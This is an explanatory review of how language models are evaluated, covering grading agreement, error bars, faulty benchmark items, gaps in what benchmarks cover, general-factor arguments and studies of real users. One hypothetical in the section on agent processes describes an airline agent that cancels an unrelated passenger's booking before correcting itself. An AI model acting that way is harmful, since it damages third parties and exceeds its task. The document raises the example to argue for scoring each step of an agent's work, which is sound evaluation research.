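1. The reports' average marks are 3, 6 and 9, and the overall average is 6. The squared differences from 6 are 9, 0 and 9. Their sum, times 2 graders, is 36. Dividing by 3 − 1 gives MSR = 18.
2. The expert's average is 5 and the machine's is 7. The squared differences from 6 are 1 and 1. Their sum, times 3 reports, is 6. Dividing by 2 − 1 gives MSC = 6.
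3. The machine is exactly two points higher each time, so nothing is left over and MSE = 0.
4. ICC(2,1) = 18 ÷ (18 + 2 × 6 ÷ 3) = 18 ÷ 22, or about 0.82.

The ordinary correlation is 1 because the machine's marks rise in step with the expert's. The ICC is lower because its marks are always two points higher than the expert's. If the gap were four points, the correlation would still be 1 but the ICC would fall to 0.53.

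The ICC also depends on how much the reports differ. If the expert gave 4, 5 and 6 and the machine 6, 7 and 8, the gap would again be two points, but the ICC would be only 0.33. Two ICCs are therefore hard to compare if one set of reports ranges from terrible to excellent and the other is all average. A reader should also look at the average error in points. A constant gap of two points is easy to correct by subtraction, whereas a low ICC caused by erratic marks isn't. (Agreement figures for real modelling reports come later.)

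### How far chance can move a score

Even with perfect grading, a score would change if the test had used different items of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of that change. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it is:

> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that gets 80% of 200 items right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

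The formula assumes that the results are independent, which is often untrue. If a model gets 80% on a contest of 30 problems with four tries at each, treating all 120 answers as independent gives a standard error of 3.7 points. But if its four tries at a problem always have the same result, there are only 30 independent results, and the standard error is 7.3 points. Asking several questions about one reading passage raises the same issue. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such clusters.

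MathArena treats repeated tries as independent. In its simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score about 96% of the time. However, the simulations kept the problems fixed, so the intervals show how much a score might change if the model took the same contest again, not how it would do on a different one.

Published error estimates are often too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical testing software understates errors by 40% to 60%, which would make the real error 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one. None of these formulas corrects for a biased judge. If a judge passes too many answers, increasing the test from 200 items to 20,000 won't correct the bias.

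### Comparing models on the same items

Suppose model A gets 80% on 200 items and model B gets 75% on another 200. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. One set of items may also have been harder than the other.

If both models answer the same 200 items, the tester can compare them item by item. Suppose both are right on 145 items and both wrong on 35, only A is right on 15, and only B is right on 5. The scores are still 80% and 75%, but the 180 items with the same result favour neither model, and the other 20 favour A by three to one. The standard error of the difference falls to about 2.2 points, so the five-point gap is now more than twice its standard error.

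This works because models tend to get the same items wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the paired error is smaller when the two models' results are positively correlated. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 70 of the 200 items and the error would be 4.2 points again. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired differences, with their errors, alongside the scores.

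A tester can also work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a gap between scores of 80% and 75% requires about 1,090 items if the models' results are independent. If the models disagree on only 10% of the items, as in the example, about 310 are enough.

Comparing many models also raises the risk of false alarms. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would find about two "significant" differences on average. The software package *evalci* (2026) therefore applies a correction across all the pairs, including those a developer might not report.

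### Faulty items

Statistical methods can't correct for a wrong answer key. Wang and colleagues built an automated auditor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for the main study, and used it to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, computing environments that lacked something the task needed, and faulty grading. It found at least one major fault, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

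The share of tasks with major faults was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%. It was 14.1% in coding, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. Most major faults in mathematics were in the instructions. In safety, about half of the faults concerned grading, partly because safety tests often rely on rubrics and LLM judges.

The automated auditor makes mistakes too. Experts reviewed 56 of the major faults it reported in 12 leading benchmarks, and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. The auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, independently fixed 21 faults, and a version of the auditor running on an older Claude model had found 14 of them. The 25.7% figure is therefore a rough estimate, but even if a quarter of the findings were false alarms, about a fifth of the tasks would still be broken.

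Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also changed some rankings. The auditor could have raised scores by wrongly flagging hard tasks as faulty, but this probably explains little of the rise on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 major faults.

Faults are especially common among items that no model can solve. Late in collecting unsolved contest problems for its Apex set, MathArena still had 24 candidates. Further checks found faults in half of them, and MathArena published the other 12.

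Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks whose grading is inherently subjective, so their audit gives no estimate for tasks such as writing a lesson plan or a modelling report.

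## What the surveyed benchmarks leave out

Better grading makes a score more accurate, but it reveals nothing about work that no item tests. To find out what benchmarks do test, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" cut these to 2,189. Screening the titles and abstracts with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. A team of 29 experts then dropped another 77 and filled in a long questionnaire on each of the remaining 445.

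### What the 445 benchmarks look like

The table gives the main results. Its last two columns come from a random sample of 46 papers that two experts read independently.

| Question | Result | Same answer from both experts | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define the phenomenon? | 78.2% of the 445 do | 54% | 0.07 |
| Do researchers dispute the definition? | Yes for 47.8% of the definitions | 49% | 0.32 |
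| How realistic are the tasks? | Fewer than 10% of the 445 use complete real-world tasks | 32% | 0.15 |
| How does the benchmark score answers? | 81.3% of the 445 use exact match at least in part | 55% | 0.51 |
| Does it use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests? | 16.0% of the 445 do | No figure | No figure |
| Does the paper offer evidence of validity? | 53.4% of the 445 do | 54% | 0.31 |

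Harmlessness is an example of a disputed phenomenon. Two benchmarks of harmlessness can both be well made and still measure different things.

Writing a database query from a question and a description of the database is an example of a complete real-world task. Partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people that the model carries out on a mock website, appear in 32.3% of the benchmarks. Exam-style questions and similar stand-ins for real tasks appear in 36.9%, and invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, appear in 40.7%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a benchmark can mix several kinds of task.

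Exact match is the only scoring method in 40.7% of the benchmarks. LLM judges appear in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, though LLM judges have probably become more common since 2024. Benchmarks also often use whatever data was easy to get, with 12.3% taking all their items that way and another 27.0% taking some.

A paper counted as giving "evidence of validity" if it merely suggested that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones, so the other 46.6% offered hardly any argument at all. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that the figure on statistics does not mean the other 84% reported only noise. A gap of 50 points on 1,000 items needs no statistical test, but a gap of two points does.

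### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and score its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If the items demand a strict output format, as they do in 21.1% of the benchmarks, test the format separately or allow retries.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible ones, for example by random sampling, and check their quality.
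4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses, explain each change, and compare scores on the two versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by holding some items back and checking whether models have already seen the material.
6. Report the number of items and the uncertainty of each main score, and describe any human raters.
7. Analyse the errors. If models fail a reasoning test mainly because they misread its tables, the test partly measures table reading.
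8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining how the tasks and the metric follow from the definition, and why the result matters in practice.

They apply the list to GSM8K as an example. The benchmark does well on its definition and original items, but its makers held no items back and published no analysis of errors. Its problems also require reading comprehension and logical reasoning, which a single score can't separate.

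Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every point. They suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each omission, which seems sensible because the effort required ranges from an afternoon for a clear definition to years of upkeep for a private set of items. The review does not compare benchmarks that follow the advice with those that don't, so it can't show which of the eight points does most to make a score useful.

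### How far to trust the review

The review covers only the six conferences, so it leaves out most benchmarks that AI companies publish on their own, as well as those in specialist journals. Tests built around the work of one profession are likely to appear in such journals, so the share of realistic tasks may be higher outside the sample. The keyword search also misses any paper that calls its test a "dataset" or an "exam" and never uses "benchmark" in its title or abstract. The review counts papers equally, so an obscure benchmark has the same weight as one that every developer reports.

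In a check of GPT-4o mini's screening on 50 papers, the model kept 8 of the 9 that a person would have kept. Nine papers are too few to show whether it misses one in twenty relevant papers or one in three.

Disagreement between the experts is a bigger problem. Across 30 questions, they gave the same answer 68% of the time on average, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524. This measure is like Cohen's kappa but assumes guessers pick every option equally often.

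For a yes-or-no question, that makes chance agreement 50%. The experts agreed 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defines its phenomenon, which gives (0.537 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.07, barely better than chance. Two people who each said yes to a random 78% of the papers would agree more often, about 66% of the time. The sample is small, so 53.7% is a rough figure, but it gives little reason to trust the 78.2%. The experts also agreed poorly on how realistic the tasks were, which weakens the "fewer than 10%" figure.

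The figure on disputed definitions is also inconsistent. The main text reports that 52.2% of the definitions are widely agreed and 47.8% disputed, but the appendix lists more disputed definitions (225) than widely agreed ones (203). The appendix counts also add up to 428, although only 348 papers were supposed to contain a definition. The data support only the rough claim that about half of the definitions are disputed.

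The review is still good evidence that weak practice is common, because reading the borderline cases differently would not turn 16% into a majority. It does not reliably show the exact size of most problems, so other counts that start from different lists are useful for particular gaps.

### The process behind an answer

Ni and colleagues name the lack of tests of a model's process as one of the field's main problems. The gap is easy to see with agents, because they leave a record of every step. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts 44 agent benchmarks by how finely they score that record. Only 4 score every turn, 10 score milestones, and the other 30 give a single score at the end.

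Suppose an airline's AI agent has to move a passenger to a later flight. It cancels someone else's booking, notices the mistake, restores the booking and then makes the right change. If only the final database is checked, it gets full marks. A second agent does everything correctly until it enters the wrong date in the last step, and it gets zero. Anyone deciding which agent to supervise more closely would want to know what each one did along the way.

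Scoring each turn takes a lot of work. A run can exceed a hundred steps, and Oh and colleagues say a person may need a couple of hours just to understand how a task is set up. It can also be unfair, since several next steps may be equally good and an agent scored against a fixed key would lose points for an unusual but sound choice. Milestones look like a reasonable compromise because they mark only the points any good solution has to reach.

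The 44 benchmarks date from February 2023 to February 2026 and are not a complete list. Oh and colleagues meant to cover problem solving and leave out safety, although one of the ten milestone benchmarks tests the safety of web agents. The count is therefore weak evidence about safety tests, where the process often matters most.

### People and complete jobs

Much work consists of dealing with people who are vague, change their minds or misunderstand. Benchmarks often replace these people with software. In τ²-bench, a test of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, a language model writes the customer's messages. That makes the test cheap and repeatable, but real customers may write less clearly than the model and give up sooner.

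*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. Two skills, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmark tasks but represent less than 5% of US employment when jobs are weighted by how much they rely on each skill. The benchmarks largely omit interpersonal skills, which most jobs need.

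The choice of occupations is just as lopsided. Most tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of the 19,179 examples. Legal work, which is 70% digital, accounts for 0.3%, or roughly 60 examples. Wang and colleagues blame convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and check.

Benchmarks don't need to match employment exactly. A job doesn't need more test items just because more people do it, and better software can help other fields. But 60 examples can't cover the variety of legal work, whatever its share of test items should be. A larger benchmark also doesn't always cover more kinds of work. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the work areas in the study, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks.

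GPT-5 assigned the tasks to occupations and skills, using a sample of tasks from each large benchmark. In a check of 90 examples, GPT-5 and two people agreed about 90% of the time, which is accurate enough for differences this large.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) used the same 41 broad work activities from O\*NET and found that 452 public benchmarks covered 24 of them. The 17 left out were physical and managerial. Wang and colleagues had found some coverage for 85.4% of the activities, partly because their set included simulated physical and social tasks and because they counted an activity as covered if a single task matched it.

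Even 24 is a generous count. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU and one is a translation test. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two, one of which is the US bar exam. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model can comfort a patient or plan a company's next year.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes that every benchmark state which work activity it represents, and separate what the finished work requires from actions that only the test environment requires. For example, an agent asked to prepare a budget through a clumsy website may fail because of the website. A reader who sees only the label "finance" and one overall score couldn't tell that this was the cause.

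### Languages and cultures

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used benchmarks are all in English. Developers often translate them, but the translated questions still test the same knowledge. An analysis the paper cites found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of the questions requiring geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. A model could do well on a Slovenian translation of MMLU while knowing very little about Slovenia.

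Some tests are written in the language they test instead of being translated into it. A Polish one has 600 manually written questions on subjects such as history, grammar and vocabulary, and in 2025 even the largest models were mediocre at the grammar and vocabulary. ITALIC takes 10,000 questions from exams set by Italian public institutions. Such tests measure knowledge of one country better but make it harder to compare models across languages, so there is still a case for using translated tests as well.

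Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, studied 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and compared some benchmarks with human judgements of models. Benchmarks written for a particular language, such as CMMLU for Chinese, had a correlation of 0.68 with local judgements, while two translated ones had 0.47 and 0.49. Some of this difference may arise because CMMLU covers different material. Translation also seems to do less harm where culture matters less. MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems, was among the science and mathematics tests with correlations of 0.70 to 0.85.

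The same study found a mismatch between what benchmarks test and how people use chatbots. Writing made up 30% to 45% of their requests in six languages, yet 66.5% of the papers focused on tasks such as classifying text and only 23.5% on producing it. English was the most common language in the collection, even though Wu and colleagues excluded benchmarks that were only in English. Languages with few digital texts appeared much less often.

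### Effects on users

A model's answer can be excellent without helping its reader. A patient may misunderstand correct advice, and a programmer who accepts working code may be unable to repair it later. To measure these effects, researchers have to observe people, ideally by comparing a group that uses the model with one that doesn't.

The closest thing to a count comes from the review by Bean and colleagues, in which experts recorded whether each paper compared its results with a more realistic setting, for example a medical exam score with how well the model supports doctors in practice. The review reports that 31.2% did. Judging by the appendix, that figure seems to combine 23 papers that made such a comparison with 119 whose benchmarks the experts considered already realistic. Only about 5% made the comparison, and it didn't have to measure any effect on users.

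The 119 papers make up about a quarter of the total, which is also hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. The experts evidently applied a looser standard of realism to the 119 papers. By either figure, the benchmarks barely measure the effect on users.

Human preference votes don't fill this gap, because they record which answer someone liked at the time, and that answer may later turn out to have misled them. User studies are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time a study finishes, which helps explain why benchmark makers avoid them.

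### Looking for a gap with BenchBrowser

A company that wants to use a model for a particular purpose rarely has time to read thousands of test items. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, describe a search tool for this situation. The user types in a purpose, such as "writing Matplotlib charts for research", and the tool looks for relevant items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. It works in three stages:

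1. A language model writes three sample test items for the purpose, in different formats. Real items seldom state which skill they test, so a sample item is easier to match than a description.
2. The tool converts the samples and the stored items into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the stored items closest to the samples.
3. A language model removes items that are clearly off topic.

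A search takes about five seconds. The user then reads the items, which is the important part because only the user knows what the job requires.

The tool shows that coverage is uneven. For "write a function in Python", 87% of the items it retrieved were relevant, compared with 48% for Rust, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that writes its software in Go could easily choose a model based on a "coding" score that includes hardly any Go items. The differences were smaller for creative writing, where relevance ranged from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction.

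The tool can also show that the choice of items changes the ranking. Diddee and colleagues tested eight models on existing benchmarks and on items the tool retrieved for the same purpose. On Hinduism, some of the best models on a multiple-choice knowledge test came close to last on retrieved items that asked them to complete a text. One of those items was about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, which is on topic but hardly tests knowledge of the religion. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge test is bad, but it is a reason to read the items.

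Ten practitioners checked the results, with three of them rating each item as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The average was 0.96 for broad topics, but this covered only the ten searches that a language model had already rated highest. For new purposes that the practitioners had suggested, which were not preselected in this way, the average was 0.70. The tool therefore finds mostly useful items, with a fair amount of noise. The raters often disagreed, usually about whether an item was fully or partly relevant.

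An empty result also needs care, because the tool may have missed suitable items, or they may be in a benchmark it doesn't search. A simple keyword search showed the same pattern for the programming languages, so the shortage of Go items in this collection is probably real, though a good Go benchmark may exist elsewhere.

### Gaps in the field and gaps in the surveys

A topic can be missing from a survey because no benchmark for it exists or because the survey omitted one that does. A new benchmark is needed only in the first case, since a better search would fix the second. The survey by Ni and colleagues covers 283 benchmarks, but by May 2026 the repository that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever* held results from 2,273. The two sources may count benchmarks differently, but the difference is large enough that a topic's absence from the survey is only weak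 evidence that no benchmark covers it.

The surveys largely neglect languages other than English. Vintar and colleagues make this criticism of both the 2023 survey by Chang and colleagues and the one by Ni and colleagues. It seems fair as a comment on emphasis, although Ni and colleagues do list tests in 40 and 46 languages and criticise cultural bias. Wu and colleagues found more than 2,000 papers, but languages with few speakers online are neglected in the field as well as in the surveys.

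Ni and colleagues list two education benchmarks, while 6.5% of the papers in the multilingual study, or about 130, drew on educational material. But much of that material may be exam questions for a model to answer. If so, the 6.5% figure doesn't show whether anyone tests how well a model teaches.

Surveys can also miss gaps in categories that appear to be covered. According to Desai and colleagues, recent releases of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, even though it is more closely linked to reasoning. A survey would list this test under bias, and the reader would see no gap. Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Two benchmarks in different categories may therefore add less variety than their names suggest, especially if an LLM judge grades both.

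Incomplete reporting also makes existing benchmarks less useful, because a reader who finds the right one may still be unable to tell whether two scores on it are comparable. The published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, an early model, include 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the testing software. Across the 31 reporting formats in the repository, an average of only 23% of the results include the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

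Management work is more clearly a gap in the field. Two studies each compared a list of what people do at work with a different set of benchmarks, and found little or nothing that tests management. Since there are hardly any such tests for the surveys to include, a better search won't help a company that wants to use a model for this work. The company will have to write its own test items or observe the model during a trial.

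## Whether a general score predicts performance on a particular job

Models that are good at mathematics are usually also good at coding, science and law. A model's average score on existing benchmarks may therefore predict how well it would do a job that has no benchmark. If so, writing a separate test for every profession would waste a lot of money. This is the most serious argument against domain-specific evaluation, and many studies support its central claim.

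### How factor analysis produces a general factor

The argument comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests.

Suppose five models have taken three tests, with these invented scores:

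| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Tutoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 35 | 41.7 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 45 | 45.0 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 55 | 58.3 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 75 | 71.7 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 65 | 75.0 |

The simplest version of the calculation, principal component analysis, has four steps:

1. Put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the total variance is 3.
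2. Calculate the correlations. They are 0.9 between knowledge and maths, 0.9 between knowledge and tutoring, and 0.8 between maths and tutoring.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three scaled scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights here are 0.59 for knowledge and 0.57 for each of the others, so the result is almost a plain average.
4. Divide the variance of that sum, 2.73, by the total of 3. The answer is 91%.

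One number per model therefore captures 91% of the variation in the table. Strict factor analysis first removes the variation unique to each test, so its percentages are not quite comparable with these. Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a common choice, keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than factors extracted from random data.

### How much one factor explains

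Real benchmarks give similar results. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% on five well-known benchmarks, though with only 19 models. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance.

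In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep, so it is a poor guide to whether a general score is good enough for a buyer. A more useful check is to hold out a benchmark and try to predict the scores on it.

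Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or jobs that take many steps with tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a version with three factors explained 81%. This small gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

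That result strongly supports the general score. But when Zhu hid one work-like benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict performance at work.

Evidence from single work activities is similar. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) sorted real chatbot requests into 143 activities from the O\*NET database and tested ten models on each. On most activities, the models ranked in much the same order as they did on the overall average. One model led by a statistically significant margin in 37 activities, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b. The models differed most on activities that involve instructing or advising people, and least on keeping records.

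### Size, date and the leading models

A general factor does not necessarily reflect a general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, because bigger models do better at almost everything. Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true drop could be zero.

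The cause doesn't matter for some choices. If newer models are better at everything, a company running a model from 2024 can expect an improvement from almost any current one. But buyers usually choose among a few models of about the same age, and these lack much of the variation that makes the factor so dominant.

A general score can mislead, as in the invented table, where model E has the higher average but model D is ten points better at tutoring. The correlations are high because A and B are poor at everything and D and E are good at everything, and they can be high whichever of D and E is better at a particular job.

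Zhu's 77% gives a rough estimate of how much a general score explains among the leading models. Their general scores might be spread only a third as widely as those of the whole group. The variance explained by the general score would then fall to a ninth, from 0.77 to about 0.086. If the prediction errors stay the same size, the unexplained variance remains 0.23. The general score would therefore explain 0.086 ÷ (0.086 + 0.23), or about 27%, of the variance among the leading models.

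Krakauer's data fit this pattern. On four benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. This is weak evidence at most, because the later group contains only four models and the benchmarks include MMLU and GSM8K, which were close to saturation by then.

### Whether shared formats create the correlation

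Two tests may also agree because they use the same format. If both are multiple-choice, a model that is good at eliminating options will do well on both, whatever their subjects. This is a real concern because Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicts similar rankings better than a shared subject does. The concern also applies to Wan and colleagues' study, which used chat requests and LLM judges for all its work activities.

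Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. The 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study include multiple-choice questions, programs that have to run, and pairwise comparisons of finished work, yet every two benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across six areas. That factor held up in tests of whether the scoring method had produced it, and it remained after the researchers removed the effect of reasoning ability, so a reasoning score would miss something about creative work.

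### GDPval and tests of finished work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on the documents and other products that professionals deliver. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer, similar benchmark, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. This format is much closer to a job than an exam is, because the model has to produce something a client might accept.

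Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, and the tasks cover less than 5% of US occupations. Each occupation has 30 tasks. If these were graded pass or fail and a model passed half, its score for that occupation would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. GDPval is therefore better suited to comparing models on office work in general than to choosing one for a particular occupation, such as accounting.

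Wan and colleagues had a language model write cheaper tests for the same occupations, for less than $1,000. These tests predicted models' GDPval scores in those occupations better than general benchmarks did, matching or beating them in most comparisons. This suggests that even a machine-written occupational test contains information that a general score lacks. With ten models, though, a change in the order of two or three can change which test predicts better.

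### AlphaEval's tasks from seven companies

For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent about a month with each of seven companies and turned the requirements for work the companies wanted done into 94 tasks in six fields, keeping the vagueness of the original requests. In one task, an agent chooses six of 24 applicants for an internship and is scored on how well its choice matches the company's. In another, it picks from 2,000 circuit boards to meet a customer's requirements at the lowest cost.

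They tested 14 combinations of a model and an agent product, the software through which the model uses files and tools. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100 and came first in three of the six fields. Claude Opus 4.6 in a different product came first in the other three, by between half a point and five points. This is weak evidence against a single score, because those leads were small and a buyer choosing only a model would have picked the same one in every field.

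A few of the other results are harder to reconcile with a single score. These are the four models that Lu and colleagues ran in OpenAI's Codex:

| Model in Codex | All six fields | Finance | Procurement | Technology research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.0 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| GLM-5 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 60.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 47.3 | 30.9 | 53.7 |

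An investment firm that used Codex and chose the model with the best overall score, Claude Opus 4.6, would have got the worst of the four at finance, almost 17 points behind GPT-5.2. Bias in the grading probably doesn't explain this, because Claude Opus 4.6 judged most of the finance tasks, and favouring its own work would have narrowed the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation too, because when Lu and colleagues ran their best combination three times, its finance score varied by only about two points. However, they did not repeat the Codex runs, and finance had only 22 tasks.

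The product a model ran in affected its score as much as the field did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.4 at finance in Claude Code and 46.0 in Codex, while GPT-5.2's overall score ranged from 39.5 to 54.9 across products. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that comparing models inside one fixed setup and comparing complete products answer different questions, so the results should not be combined in one ranking. A model's general score is weak evidence about a product that combines the model with other software.

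Low scores also need interpretation. No combination scored more than 38.9 in human resources. If the company in the internship task also chose six applicants, picking six at random would score about 25 on average, so the agents did only somewhat better than chance. That may mean they judge people badly, or that another employer would have chosen different applicants.

### Good answers that did not help patients

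All the tests so far score the output of the model or product, but in many jobs somebody else then has to use that output. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, reports a randomised study of medical advice at Oxford. Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led this study. In it, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of a health problem as if it were their own. They had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search.

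| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. Many people then failed to pick out the right suggestion. A model offered 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of which were correct, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate.

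The usual tests did not predict these failures. The models nearly always scored higher on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions than their users did on the scenarios. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. Tests in which a language model played the patient were not much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

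Three models are too few to check whether the one with the best general score helped people most, so the study doesn't refute the general factor. It does show a limit of the argument, which is about how models rank. A general score could rank all three correctly without showing that none of them was more useful than a web search, and a health service would need to know that before offering any of them to patients.

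The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of a more recent product, ChatGPT Health, which recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department in more than half of clear emergencies. So the problem probably remains, although that test measured the advice and not what people did with it.

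Trained users may benefit more from a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians assessed skin conditions with a model's help. Their accuracy rose, but they also trusted the model in some cases where it was wrong. A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes for 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. Because failures were rare, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit.

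### Predicting success from what a task demands

A single score treats all tasks as needing the same mix of abilities. A newer approach, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), rates how much of each ability a task needs and compares those demands with the model's strengths. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Nature published in 2026. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the first version rates 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions.

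*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes how the prediction works. Written rubrics turn each item into a list of demand levels. Researchers then run a model on the items and record which it gets right. They use these results to train a second program, called an assessor, to estimate the model's chance of success on a new item from its demand levels alone, before the model answers it.

Suppose a job needs level 2 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. Model A has level 5 knowledge and level 3 reasoning, and model B has level 4 in both. A general score that averages the two levels would rate the models equal. Comparing each level with the job's demands shows that only B meets both, because A's reasoning is one level too low.

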